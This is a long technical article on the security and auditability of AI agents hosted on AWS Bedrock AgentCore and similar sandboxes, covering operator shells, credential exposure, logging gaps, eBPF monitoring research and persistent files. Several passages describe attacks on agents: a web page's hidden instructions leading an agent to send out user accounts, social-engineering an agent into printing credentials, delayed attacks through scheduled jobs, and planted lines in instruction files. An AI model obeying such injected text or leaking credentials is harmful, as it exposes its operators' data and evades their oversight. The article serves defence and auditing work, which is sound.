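AWS documents the exposure of credentials inside the microVM as part of the design. Under what it calls shared responsibility, AWS is responsible for the infrastructure and for isolating microVMs from one another, while the customer is responsible for who can call the runtime, what commands they run there and what the execution role can do. AWS also tells customers to give the role no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent have, and the first premise is false for customers who do so.

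AgentCore doesn't check that a session belongs to the person who asks for it, so the customer's software also has to track which user each session belongs to. An operator who has command permission for a runtime and another user's session ID may be able to enter that user's session.

AWS does treat some ways to bypass the model as flaws. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of the company Stealth, found that a caller could send AgentCore's managed harness a message formatted like a tool call from the model, and the harness would run the tool without calling the model. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) reports that AWS fixed this in its managed service by rejecting such messages.

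Both cases bypass the model, but the callers' permissions differ. In Stealth's case, someone with permission only to send requests could directly run the agent's tools, which can include a shell. BeyondTrust's caller already had permission to run commands. AWS's position is consistent if IAM is the security boundary that matters, but it does little to help a company that wrote its access rules into the agent's instructions.

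One objection to this alarm is that ordinary cloud servers have worked this way for years. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, also provides role credentials through a metadata service, and anyone who can run programs on the server can normally use them. BeyondTrust itself says AgentCore uses the same mechanism. In *AWS AgentCore*, Sonrai Security likewise calls privilege escalation through EC2 roles "nothing new", though it thinks companies understand the risk less well for AI tools.

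The objection is right that BeyondTrust didn't find a new kind of vulnerability, but that doesn't make companies safe. Plenty of them have given EC2 servers roles that were too powerful, and agents make this mistake easier. Administrators know that letting someone log in to a server means handing over the server. They may not realize that granting every AgentCore permission with a wildcard includes permission to run commands, when they only mean to let a colleague use an agent. According to BeyondTrust, AWS's ready-made policy for full AgentCore access also includes that permission.

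Agents' roles can also be much broader than their tasks. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that one agent's role, created by default by AWS's starter toolkit, could read other agents' memories and download any container image in the same AWS account. AWS's security team replied that these default roles "should never be used in a production system". Zenity Labs also found excessive default permissions, and SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* says AWS addressed the remaining problems only in September 2026. A company still using one of these roles should check what the role can do now.

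### An employee with two roles within reach

Suppose the company with the invoice problem also hosts an agent that answers questions about bills. The agent's execution role, `invoice-agent`, can read and overwrite the invoices of all 9,000 customers. Lena works in customer support under the role `support-staff`, which lets her read support tickets and send requests to the agent, but she can't open the invoice store directly. The agent is instructed to discuss only the customer named in an open ticket.

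An administrator gives Lena every AgentCore permission so she can help with testing. She asks the agent for all the invoices, and it refuses. She then opens a shell in the agent's runtime and requests the same files from the storage service, which receives a valid request from `invoice-agent` and sends them. She could also overwrite an invoice, but she couldn't read the payroll files because `invoice-agent` can't.

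| Change to the set-up | What Lena can get through a shell |
|---|---|
| None | Read and overwrite all 9,000 customers' invoices |
| The role can only read the current month's invoices | Read that month's invoices for every customer |
| Only two named operators can run commands | Nothing, because she can't open a shell |
| A service outside the runtime holds the invoice credentials | Whatever that service will fetch for her, with no invoice credentials to copy |

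A narrower role limits the damage, but Lena can still ignore the rule about open tickets because it exists only in the agent's instructions. The company could split the invoices among several agents with different roles, which would help more but take more work to maintain.

If her command permissions are taken away, she can still ask the agent to do things but can no longer use its role directly. The two named operators would still have all of `invoice-agent`'s access, and whether the company should trust them with it depends partly on approval rules. Code could also reach an agent's credentials without anyone opening a shell. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes one way this could happen, through flaws in a Python helper for installing packages. AWS has since fixed those flaws.

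Moving the invoice credentials outside the runtime would stop Lena from stealing them there, but it wouldn't necessarily stop her from reading the invoices. The agent would send its request to a separate service, which would check it, add the credentials and pass it to the invoice store. Lena could send the same kind of request from her shell, and if the service trusted everything from the runtime, it would fetch the invoices for her. This is still better than letting her leave with working credentials, because she could misuse the access only while she could reach the service.

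The separate service has to know which user the request is for. In a method AWS has described, the employee's login token carries facts such as her department, and the agent passes them on to the services that hold the data. Those services then decide what she may see (Help Net Security, *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated*, 2026). In her own session, Lena would get only what support staff are allowed to read, whether she asked the agent or used the shell. If she could enter a colleague's session, she might find the colleague's token there, so the company would still have to control who can open which session.

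On AgentCore's managed harness, AWS offers credentials scoped to each user only when callers authenticate with bearer tokens. The company in the example might therefore adopt tokens to protect its invoices, but it would then have to find out whether callers can also use them to open shells. It couldn't remove the execution role, because AgentCore requires one for a runtime, but it could limit the role's permissions to little more than calling the model and writing logs.

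Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, goes further than recommending narrow roles. He wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should at most inherit the employee's permissions, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). Under that rule, Lena would gain no extra permissions from the agent's role.

The rule creates a problem for agents that are useful because they can do something the user can't. A company might want an agent to tell support staff whether a customer has paid without letting them read the accounts. Ordinary business software routinely does this by controlling which facts it releases. An agent that works this way needs a stronger role than its users have, so the company can't also give those users a shell.

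AWS's newer tools may make narrow permissions easier to manage. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS IAM for Agents, announced at re:Invent, gives every agent its own verifiable identity. But a separate identity wouldn't by itself stop Lena from using the agent's credentials once she was inside the runtime.

### Agents that anyone in the company can use

Lena needed a shell because the agent refused her. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, often succeeded using only the chat window. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports on six months of these assessments, mostly of agents connected to chat.

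The most common failure was a lack of access control. The testers found several agents that held individual users' credentials and would answer any authorised user on the internal network, so an employee could get one to act with a colleague's permissions. The testers could often also collect the credentials and use them elsewhere.

Many of the secrets the testers found were in plain text, including tokens in Git repositories, `.env` files, command histories and environment variables. Some were refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens, so they can remain useful for much longer than AgentCore's temporary credentials. A narrow execution role doesn't limit what someone can do with these tokens, because they carry their own permissions.

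Blocking outbound network connections slowed the testers down, because they had to work through the agent and restart sessions when it began refusing. They could still often get credentials out by persuading the agent to print them in the chat. Claiming to be "debugging" or to be "admin users" regularly worked. An employee who had only one of the three permissions, to send requests, ended up with credentials the company had meant for the agent.

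NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it assessed or what proportion failed, so the report isn't evidence of how common these problems are elsewhere. But it shows why taking away Lena's shell might not be enough. If her agent had a command tool and was poor at judging who was entitled to ask, she could have told it she was an administrator and had it fetch the invoices. NVIDIA recommends restricting each agent to named users, and says agents that didn't respond to anyone else were significantly harder to test.

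## What the logs record and what they miss

A company that lets only two named operators open shells may still have to find out what one of them did. Suppose an invoice changes at 15:06, and the storage service's log shows that the role `invoice-agent` changed it. The agent and anyone with a shell in its runtime both act under that role, so the log doesn't show which of them made the change. To find out, the company has to check other records, which different programs keep in different places.

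On AgentCore, two AWS services can log terminal access. CloudTrail logs requests to AWS services and can record the API call that opened a shell or submitted a command. CloudWatch collects logs from running software and can hold the command's text. A terminal recording is a replayable copy of what a terminal displayed, sometimes with the keystrokes. A system-level trace lists processes, file operations and network connections, using data from the operating system rather than the agent's own log. The fifth record is the agent's transcript.

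| Record | Who acted | What they typed | What ran | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API call | The cloud identity that made the call | Nothing | Nothing beyond the call itself | Nothing |
| Submitted command | Only through the matching API record | The full text of a one-shot command | The command, but not what it went on to start | Nothing |
| Terminal recording | Whoever opened the session, if the recorder checks identity | Whatever the screen showed, sometimes every key | Only what programs displayed | Little, except by guesswork |
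| System-level trace | A Linux account and a parent process | The arguments of programs that started | Processes, files and connections within the tracer's scope | The model's request, if the tracer captures it |
| Agent transcript | The agent, and people who wrote to it | Messages and tool calls | Commands the harness ran, with their output | The user's request and sometimes the model's stated reasons |

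An operator's reasons are the hardest thing to find. The transcript records the user's requests, but none of the five shows why an operator typed a command in a second shell, unless someone asked for a reason and stored the answer.

### Commands and shells leave different logs

An operator can read an agent's settings by sending `cat /workspace/config.json` as a one-shot command. AWS says AgentCore then logs the request ID and the command's text in the agent's CloudWatch log group. The service returns the file's contents to the operator but doesn't log them.

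If the operator opens an interactive shell and types the same line, CloudWatch records only the request ID and connection details. AWS says terminal input and output "is not logged by the service". A connection can last an hour, so one entry could cover two hundred commands. AWS therefore advises customers to watch for unexpected connection patterns when operators use the interactive shell, and for unexpected command patterns when the commands themselves are logged.

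AWS's security advice is easy to misread because it covers both calls and recommends CloudWatch for auditing commands, but doesn't mention that this leaves out whatever someone types in a shell.

AWS doesn't explain the difference, but a one-shot call contains one complete command, which is easy to store. A shell receives a stream of keystrokes, including corrections, passwords and edits inside full-screen programs. To keep a usable log, the service would also have to store what appeared on the screen, including sensitive data such as a customer's invoice.

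A company that wants a record of the commands' text could let its operators run only one-shot commands. The log would then contain every line they submitted, though a line such as `bash /tmp/fix.sh` shows little about what the script did. However, one-shot commands run as root and interactive shells apparently don't, so operators could do more damage inside the machine with one-shot commands.

To detect stolen credentials, BeyondTrust suggests an alert that searches these command logs for the metadata service's address or the phrase `security-credentials`. The alert would have caught BeyondTrust's own test. But if someone ran `aws s3 cp` to download an invoice, the command-line tool would fetch the role's credentials by itself, and neither string would appear in the log. The alert also can't detect anything typed in an interactive shell.

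But logging everything can expose secrets. AgentCore's Code Interpreter, a separate sandbox for running code, can log both the submitted code and its output once the customer sets up log delivery. When BeyondTrust repeated its credential test there, the log entry contained the credentials. Anyone who could read the log could have used them until they expired.

### Whether CloudTrail records these calls by default

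According to AWS's documentation, CloudTrail records both calls, with the caller's identity, the time, the source address and the response status. BeyondTrust says the one-shot call is invisible until the customer enables data events.

CloudTrail records these calls, as AWS says, but only after the customer enables it, so BeyondTrust is right about the default. CloudTrail separates management events, such as creating a runtime, from data events, which are operations performed on or in an existing resource. The one-shot call that BeyondTrust captured is categorized as "Data". AWS's *Logging data events* states, "By default, trails and event data stores do not log data events." It lists AgentCore runtimes and their endpoints among the resources for which customers can enable this logging at extra cost.

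The call that opens an interactive shell is probably a data event too, since it acts on the same runtimes and endpoints. The evidence is less direct, because BeyondTrust's record predates these shells and AWS's page on them doesn't give the event's category. A company can check by opening a shell and looking for the record.

An organization should enable data events before an incident, since enabling them afterward won't recover the missing records. With the default settings, an investigator could find out who created a runtime and which role they attached to it, but not who later ran commands there.

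Customers can limit the cost by logging only calls with certain names. A filter for exactly `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` would leave out `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommandShell`, the same gap as in BeyondTrust's sample access rule.

BeyondTrust's record is an example of the logging that customers pay for. It shows that the caller used the role `attacker-agentcore` under the session name `attacker-session`, with credentials issued five seconds earlier and no second login factor. It also includes the caller's software library, the agent session ID and a status of 200, which means success, but the field for the request's contents is empty.

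The status in CloudTrail shows only whether the API call succeeded. AWS doesn't count a failing command as an API error, so a failed test run would look the same as one that passed. To find out what the caller ran, an investigator has to search CloudWatch for the call's request ID.

The logs may also not show which person acted. If five operators share a role, investigators can tell them apart in the record only if the company makes each use a personal session name. When callers use bearer tokens with AgentCore Gateway, AWS says CloudTrail records claims from the token instead of the usual AWS identity. AWS also advises customers to keep personal information out of the claim that identifies the caller. If a company follows that advice, an investigator would need a list that matches those identifiers to employees. AWS's description is of the gateway, so a company that uses tokens on its runtimes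 should check what its own records contain.

### What a terminal recording leaves out

AgentCore doesn't log terminal content but streams it to the client, where a customer can record it. Adaptive's *Agent* describes exo, a platform that lets people open an agent's terminal from a browser or a command line. The connection normally passes through exo's control plane, the central service that manages the agents. There, exo saves the session as an asciicast, a text file of terminal output with timings. It also records who connected to which agent and when in a separate event.

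A company could put a similar recorder in front of AgentCore's shells. Only the recorder should then have permission to open them, because an operator with the same permission could bypass it. Recording in exo has a similar weakness. Adaptive promises to record only connections through the control plane, so an administrator with direct access to the cluster could probably open a shell without being recorded.

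Even a recording of the whole session can omit most of what happened. If an operator types `./fix_dates.sh` and the script rewrites 300 invoices and prints "done", the recording shows only the script's name and "done". AWS's example of a long-running job, `nohup python train.py > /tmp/train.log 2>&1 &`, runs in the background and sends its output to a file, so the screen shows little more than a process number. The job can also continue after the recording ends.

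Programs that ask for a password normally stop the terminal from displaying what the person types, so a recording of the output contains the prompt but not the password. Recording the keystrokes would capture the password, which the company may not want in its archive. Keystrokes are also hard to interpret without the screen. For example, an operator can repeat an earlier command by pressing the up arrow and Enter, and only the screen shows which command it was.

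Exo redacts terminal output before storing it. This keeps secrets out of the archive but can also remove evidence. If the redaction covered customer numbers, an investigator could see that an operator had opened an invoice but not which customer it belonged to.

Shared sessions make it harder to tell who typed a line. The person who starts an exo session can give a colleague control, and then both can type. The event log may show that both were connected, but the screen looks the same whichever of them typed.

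An investigator could also wrongly take a terminated exo session to mean that the work had stopped. Terminating a session closes only the record on the dashboard and does not affect the agent's container. Cancelling a run, by contrast, stops the agent's processes.

Exo lets people give a reason when they start a run, and Adaptive's example is "manual rerun". That is more than AgentCore's logs contain, but the reason helps only if people write something useful.

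### Tracing the operating system

A system-level trace would include the 300 files that `./fix_dates.sh` rewrote. It usually wouldn't show why they were rewritten, because the kernel handles a file write the same way whether a user asked for the change or a malicious web page misled the agent. Three recent research tools are meant to link such events to what the agent was doing. All three use eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that runs small, pre-checked programs when a chosen event occurs, such as a process starting.

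*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines kernel events and the agent's conversation with its model in one trace. It reads the conversation inside the encryption library, before outgoing text is encrypted and after incoming text is decrypted. It links a model's reply to a later event by checking whether the event came from a process descended from the agent, whether it occurred within about half a second of the reply, and whether it contains a file name, command or web address from the reply. A second language model then checks the combined trace for anything suspicious.

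In one test, an agent had to build a program whose README led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model classified this as an attack with high confidence. In another test, AgentSight identified an agent that kept repeating a failed web search. These cases are promising, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the tool misses attacks or flags harmless work. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

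AgentSight keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants. This reduces noise, but the trace would normally omit commands an operator runs in a second shell, because that shell isn't a descendant of the agent. An investigator might then not realise that someone else had been on the machine.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, follow files as well as processes and don't read prompts at all. Their tool starts by marking the agent's process. The mark then spreads in four ways:

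- A process passes it to any process it starts.
- A marked process passes it to a file by writing to it.
- A marked file passes it to any process that reads it.
- A marked process passes it back to its parent when it ends.

The paper's formula for this is τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t)). τ(t) is a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each marked process or file, and C(t) describes the event at step t, such as a process writing to a file. The product ⊗ gives the items that the event marks, and ∨ adds them to those already marked, so the formula never removes a mark.

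In the test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. Langfuse, a widely used tool that records what an agent application reports about itself, did not trace the chain past the file. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two machines. The team had scripted the chain in advance, so the result shows that the tool follows its rules reliably, not that it would find an unknown attack. Agent-Warden slowed the workload by 0.2–3.5%. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it misses some kinds of file access, doesn't yet follow network connections, and can lose its marks on files when memory runs short or the machine restarts.

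Under these rules, if an operator typed `cat invoices.py` just to read a file the agent had written, `cat` would pick up the mark from the file and pass it to his shell when it ended. Every command he ran afterwards would inherit it. The full graph would still show which process changed which file, but a list of marked files would mix the files he changed with those the agent changed.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses delayed attacks. In its example, an attacker gets an agent to schedule a job that gives the attacker remote access an hour later. By then the agent may have exited, and the system's scheduler starts the job, so AgentSight can't link the job to the agent. AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a numbered label and attaches it to the files, processes and network connections that follow from that prompt. When the scheduler opens the agent's file an hour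 later, the scheduler receives the label too.

AgentLoupe traced this attack to the exchange that caused it. It also traced a second attack, in which one session left a malicious instruction in a file and a later session followed it. Bao and colleagues say they haven't measured how often the labels are wrong or missing. AgentLoupe slowed two of three tasks more than AgentSight did on the same computer. Writing code took 8.0% longer with AgentLoupe and 2.5% longer with AgentSight, and compiling a program took 7.7% and 1.7% longer.

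An operator could get the agent's label here too, because a process receives a file's label when it opens the file. None of the three papers reports a test with a person working in a second shell beside the agent, or a test on AgentCore, where a customer would need to be able to load eBPF programs in the microVM.

The traces have to be protected too, because AgentSight and AgentLoupe store decrypted prompts, which can make their records as sensitive as a transcript. Cui and colleagues also assume that nobody hostile controls the kernel or the program that loads the monitor, so the evidence depends on the machine's administrators being trustworthy. Someone with root access might be able to stop the monitor.

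For a customer who can't run such a tool on AgentCore, a weaker option is VPC Flow Logs, which AWS recommends for runtimes connected to the customer's private network. These logs record network traffic, which could reveal an unexpected upload, but they don't identify the process that sent it.

### Who changed the invoice?

The events around the change at 15:06 help explain it. A user has asked the agent to correct the date on customer 4417's invoice, and an operator named Jonas is helping with a separate problem. The agent and Jonas both use the file `/workspace/4417.json` and the role `invoice-agent`.

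- 15:02: the agent corrects the date and uploads the file to the invoice store.
- 15:04: Jonas opens an interactive shell in the agent's session.
- 15:06: Jonas changes the total and uploads the file with AWS's command-line tool.
- 15:09: the agent adds a missing postcode and uploads the file again.

The next day the customer complains that the total is wrong. The company had enabled data events for both AgentCore and the store, so the store's record shows three uploads, all by `invoice-agent`.

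| Record | What it shows about 15:06 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The store's API record | `invoice-agent` uploaded the file | Who or what was using the role |
| AgentCore's API record | Jonas opened a shell two minutes earlier | What he did there |
| CloudWatch | Details of his connection | What he typed |
| Agent transcript | Uploads at 15:02 and 15:09, and none at 15:06 | Whether a script the agent had started made the upload |
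| Terminal recording, if there is one | Jonas's edit and his upload command | Why he changed the total |
| System-level trace of the whole machine, if there is one | An upload by a process that his shell started | Why he changed the total |

Without the last two records, the company can only reason by elimination. The agent's transcript shows no upload at 15:06, and Jonas had a shell open, so he probably made the upload. But an agent can run a script whose actions never appear in the transcript, as with the tampered skill that uploaded private keys. The store's record might also include the name of the software behind each upload. That would help if the agent and Jonas used different programs, but it wouldn't be proof, because a caller can change the name.

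The file doesn't help much either. Its modification time now shows the agent's edit at 15:09. Its owner doesn't distinguish the agent from a person using the shell. BeyondTrust found AgentCore running the agent's process under the account `agentcore-runtime-user`, and the Classmethod engineer's interactive shell used an account with the same name.

Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove a general version of this problem in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. If an agent works on two assignments at once and the logs don't record which assignment each action belonged to, there is more than one way to divide the actions between the assignments that fits the same logs. Their six-action example doesn't quite work, because the two divisions they compare are identical. The proof doesn't depend on the example, though, since moving any one action to the other assignment would leave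 the logs unchanged. Likewise, the store's record would be the same if Jonas had made the 15:02 upload and the agent the 15:06 one.

Timing can still make one explanation far more likely than another. Mishra and Sharad regard inferring the explanation from timing as guesswork that gets worse when several tasks overlap. They want software to attach the assignment's identity to each action as it happens. An agent session ID wouldn't be enough here, because Jonas and the agent shared a session.

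A system-level trace separates them by showing which process started the upload, but this can mislead in two situations. If Jonas had typed the upload command into Claude Code after an exclamation mark, the harness would have run it, and the process would have looked like the agent's. An agent might also start processes that looked like an operator's. AWS says every microVM contains a small platform server that can provide shell access, and warns customers to restrict the agent's access to it. If an agent did get a shell this way, CloudTrail could help reveal it, because it should have no record of anyone opening that shell.

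### From what happened to who is responsible

Suppose the company has a full recording and knows that Jonas changed the total. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor needs to know five things: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. The recording shows the action and some of the context.

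The company's policy might allow operators to change a total only with a manager's approval. If no record has a place for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether Jonas followed the policy, even with another hour of terminal video. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable, and they show that one missing field is enough to cause it, however many events the logs contain. They admit this isn't a deep result, but it's useful to a company deciding what to record, which in this case should include an approval number.

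Responsibility can also be divided. The customer received the version of the invoice that the agent uploaded at 15:09, which included the total Jonas had typed. A record of the last upload would show that it came from the agent. If Jonas had instead messaged the agent to change the total, the agent would have run every process, and only the transcript would have shown that someone asked for the change. The company would still need to know whether Jonas or the user sent the message.

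Nian and colleagues show that better records needn't be slow. Their program, Aegis, checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and signs a record of the decision. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, which is very little compared with the seconds a model can take to reply. But Aegis identifies the immediate caller more reliably than the original requester. In the invoice example, it would record the agent's two uploads but not Jonas's, because his shell commands don't go through the agent's tools.

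### Keeping the operator and the agent apart

The simplest improvement is for Jonas to use his own role when he changes an invoice, so that the store records his identity at 15:06. He shouldn't bring his credentials into the microVM to do this, because the agent could read them there if it shared his Linux account. He could make the change from his own computer instead, or through an internal service that authenticates him.

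If the agent and the person at the terminal used separate Linux accounts, a new file's owner would show which of them had created it. Separate accounts wouldn't necessarily stop either from changing the other's files. AWS says AgentCore's persistent file systems store permissions but don't enforce them within a session.

Request IDs would have helped more if Jonas had used a one-shot command. CloudTrail would have linked the ID to his identity, CloudWatch would have linked it to the text of his upload command, and the time of the command would have matched the store's record. With an interactive shell, the logs link the ID only to details of the connection. The upload is a separate request to the store with its own ID, so only the timing connects it to the shell.

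Unless the company keeps its own list of which user each session belongs to, it might identify Jonas but not know whose task he interrupted.

These records are useful only if nobody has altered them. A transcript stored in the microVM is weak evidence of what Jonas did, because he might be able to edit it from his shell. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. At the second, an append-only log prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, each entry in a hash-chained log includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. At the highest, a digital signature lets an outsider check the log without trusting the system that produced it.

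A hash chain alone wouldn't stop someone who could rewrite the whole log, since they could recalculate every hash. The signing key therefore has to be kept where neither Jonas nor the agent can reach it.

AWS suggests that customers consider storing CloudTrail data events for its gateway in a separate AWS account to keep them organised. This could also protect the events, provided that the people who run the agents can't delete anything there. Signatures and separate accounts protect only what the company has recorded, so they can't recover the commands from Jonas's shell that AgentCore never logged.

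## What remains after a disconnect or the end of a session

Jonas's connection ended sometime after he changed the invoice total, but his shell may have kept running in the agent's microVM for hours. The connection, the shell, the microVM and the stored files have different lifetimes.

| | What ends it on AgentCore | What goes with it | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network connection | A network failure, Ctrl+], the one-hour limit, or another client using the same shell ID | Missed output beyond the 256 KB that the service replays | The shell and everything running in it |
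| Shell process | `exit`, Ctrl+D, or the end of the microVM | Its variables and working directory | Files, the agent, and background jobs started to outlast the shell |
| Agent session's microVM | 15 minutes without activity, eight hours of running, a request to stop it, or a failed health check | Memory, processes, and files outside persistent storage | The session ID and anything in persistent storage |
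| Stored files and snapshots | Deletion or expiry, under rules that vary by product | The stored data | Copies elsewhere |

The microVM's two time limits are defaults. According to AWS's *LifecycleConfiguration*, customers can set each of them anywhere from one minute to eight hours.

AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* explains that a session stays valid after its microVM shuts down, until the customer deletes the runtime. The next request with the same session ID starts a new microVM, which by default restores nothing from the old one, not even the conversation history. An operator who reuses yesterday's session ID may therefore find a bare workspace and an agent with no record of the task.

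An operator could also lose the machine while a job is still running on it. AgentCore judges whether a session is idle partly from a status that the agent's code reports. AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime* says the code should report `HealthyBusy` during background work, because the idle time starts counting when the status changes to `Healthy`. AWS suggests starting long jobs from interactive shells, but the agent's code wouldn't normally know about an operator's job. It could report `Healthy` while the job was running, and AgentCore might then shut the machine down before the job finished. AWS's list of what counts as activity includes requests, one-shot commands and the agent's background tasks, but not interactive shells, so an operator should test whether an open shell keeps the session active before relying on it.

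Conversely, if the status code mistakenly renews the timestamp at every check, the idle limit never takes effect, and anything an operator left running can continue until the microVM reaches its maximum lifetime.

An operator can kill an E2B sandbox unintentionally by disconnecting from its terminal. E2B says this happens with terminals opened by the `create` command, but not with those opened by `connect`. It also says that terminals a program opens through E2B's software library last 60 seconds unless the program sets another limit.

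### Reconnecting to a shell on AgentCore

Suppose Jonas returns the next day to recalculate old invoices with a script that takes two hours and prints 2 KB of output per second. At 10:00 he opens a shell in the agent's session under the ID `invoice-repair` and starts the script. At 10:20 his network fails. The script continues, because the shell that started it is still running.

To reconnect, he needs both the session ID and the shell ID. If he had detached with Ctrl+], AgentCore's command-line tool would have printed a reconnect command containing both. After a network failure, he depends on his client having stored them. If he supplied only the shell ID, AgentCore would create a new session and open an empty shell under the same name. AWS's software library has a `reconnected` flag that shows whether a client has joined an existing shell.

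Jonas reconnects at 10:30, and the service replays up to 256 KB of recent output. His script printed 2 KB per second, so the replay covers 128 seconds, about a fifth of the 1,200 KB printed during the 600 seconds he was away. It doesn't include an error message from 10:25. A script that printed 100 bytes per second would have taken more than 40 minutes to fill the buffer. Jonas could also have sent the output to a file, which would have kept all of it for as long as the file lasted.

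At 11:30 the new connection reaches the one-hour limit, and the service closes it with code 1008. Jonas can reconnect to the same shell for another hour. AWS also uses this code when a client sends too many frames or reads output too slowly, so the code alone doesn't show why a connection ended.

A shell can still last as long as its microVM, but the limit forces the client to authenticate again, because AWS checks credentials when a connection opens. If the company withdrew Jonas's permission at 10:45, his open connection might last until 11:30. He would then be unable to reconnect, but the script would keep running.

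Detached shells count towards the limit of ten per runtime. If Jonas supplied only the session ID after each network failure, he would leave another shell behind, and with ten open the service would reject his next connection. AWS advises closing shells explicitly, but he would need their IDs to reconnect to them. Stopping the session would clear the shells but also interrupt the agent. He could probably avoid that by killing the leftover processes with a one-shot command, since those commands ran as root in the Classmethod test.

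A colleague who connects with the ID `invoice-repair` disconnects Jonas and takes over his shell, including its working directory, any running program and any half-typed command. AWS tells clients not to reconnect automatically after being displaced, because two clients that did so would keep disconnecting each other. If two clients claim the same shell at the same moment, AgentCore may return an error, and the client can retry after one second. E2B, by contrast, lists sharing a terminal between several clients as a use of its reconnection feature.

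The colleague also gets the replay, which may include a password if Jonas has just displayed one. Anyone else who obtained both IDs and had permission to connect could read the password too.

The replay buffer helps someone resume work, but it can't serve as an audit record because new output pushes out old output. Jonas could clear an embarrassing command from it by printing 300 KB of anything. A company can recover dropped output only if a client recorded it. Even a recorder placed in front of the shell would have missed nearly eight minutes of Jonas's session if its connection to AgentCore had failed from 10:20 to 10:30.

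### Persistent files and saved memory

AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime* describes two kinds of persistent storage that customers can configure to keep files after the microVM is terminated. Session storage, which AWS manages and which is still in preview, gives each session its own directory. Customers can also attach their own Amazon EFS or S3 Files storage, which several sessions and agents can share.

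AWS's *Instances* describes a newer option for longer tasks, in which sessions run on EC2 servers for up to 14 days and two agents can work on the same files in one session. AgentCore keeps the configured disk volumes when it stops a session and attaches them to a new server when the session resumes.

E2B can save a sandbox's memory as well as its files, either by pausing the sandbox or by taking a snapshot that customers can use to start new sandboxes.

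| Storage | What it keeps | Who can use it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore session storage | One directory | That session | 14 days without a request, or a new runtime version |
| EFS or S3 Files | The attached file system | Every session and agent that mounts it | The customer |
| Volumes on AgentCore Instances | The mounted volumes | Agents in that session | Deleting the session |
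| Paused E2B sandbox | Files, memory and processes, or files only | That sandbox | Killing the sandbox |
| E2B snapshot | Files, memory and processes | Every sandbox started from it | Deleting the snapshot |

Whether an edit outlasts an AgentCore microVM depends on its directory, and persistent directories must be under `/mnt/`. A change to `/mnt/workspace/AGENTS.md` would survive in session storage, but a change to Codex's settings in the home directory would normally disappear with the microVM. Changes to system files most likely disappear too, since the Classmethod engineer found that the base image is read-only and changes go to a separate layer.

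If an operator changes a file in shared EFS storage, every agent that reads the file gets the new version, and updating the runtime doesn't restore the old one. With S3 Files, another shared storage option, changes also sync in both directions between the agent's directory and the storage bucket, so someone could change an agent's files without opening a shell. AWS says all operations through one access point run under a single Linux identity that the customer chooses, so file ownership doesn't show who made a change.

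File permissions give little protection, because AgentCore stores them in persistent file systems but doesn't enforce them. An operator could run `chmod 444` on `AGENTS.md`, and a file listing would show it as read-only, but the agent could still overwrite it. AWS says this is because the agent is the only user in the microVM, but that doesn't fit very well now that operators can log in to it.

With EFS and S3 Files, a company can instead leave write permission out of the execution role. The storage service would then reject changes made under that role, whether they came from the agent or an operator's shell. People who need to edit the files would do so from somewhere else, with their own permissions.

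Saved memory can include data nobody meant to store. AWS says it clears a microVM's memory after the session. When a customer pauses an E2B sandbox, E2B by default saves the running processes and their data, including any passwords they held, and keeps them until the customer kills the sandbox. E2B kills a sandbox that reaches its time limit by default, so it saves this data only if the customer chooses to pause.

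A pause that saves only files, by contrast, doesn't preserve running processes. In the example in E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots*, a program writes `data.txt`, starts a background process and pauses the sandbox. After the sandbox resumes, the file is still there, but the process is gone because the sandbox has rebooted.

E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* adds that taking a snapshot cuts any open terminal connections. An operator could therefore lose the connection when a colleague takes a snapshot, and the snapshot would include whatever the operator had left running.

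### Changes that outlast the operator

A one-line change can affect an agent long after the operator has left if a program reads or runs that line again. Instruction files are an easy place to make such a change. *Bad Memory* (2026) notes that Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md` and Codex loads `AGENTS.md` at the start of a session, and that the agent can update these files itself.

 

Tool configurations can contain the command that starts a local tool, and a hook is a command that the harness runs at a set moment, such as the start of a session. A background process can run without the harness loading anything.

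Suppose an operator is still investigating the invoice that fell on different dates in Berlin and in UTC. As an experiment, he adds "Treat all order times as UTC" to an `AGENTS.md` file on shared storage, then forgets it. The running agent has already loaded the old version, so nothing seems to happen. Three days later, another session loads the new line, and its agent changes the invoice code to match. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an agent has no way to tell who wrote an entry in such a file. It would therefore treat the operator's experiment as standing guidance.

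The forgotten line is accidental contamination. It would have been a deliberate repair if the operator had confirmed that the live service uses UTC and recorded the rule for future sessions.

Agents can also contaminate their own files during ordinary work. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 20 test tasks in which a legitimate request leads to a leak. In one kind of task, someone debugging a connection asks the agent to read a configuration file and save the key findings to memory. The agent saves the file's passwords in its persistent notes.

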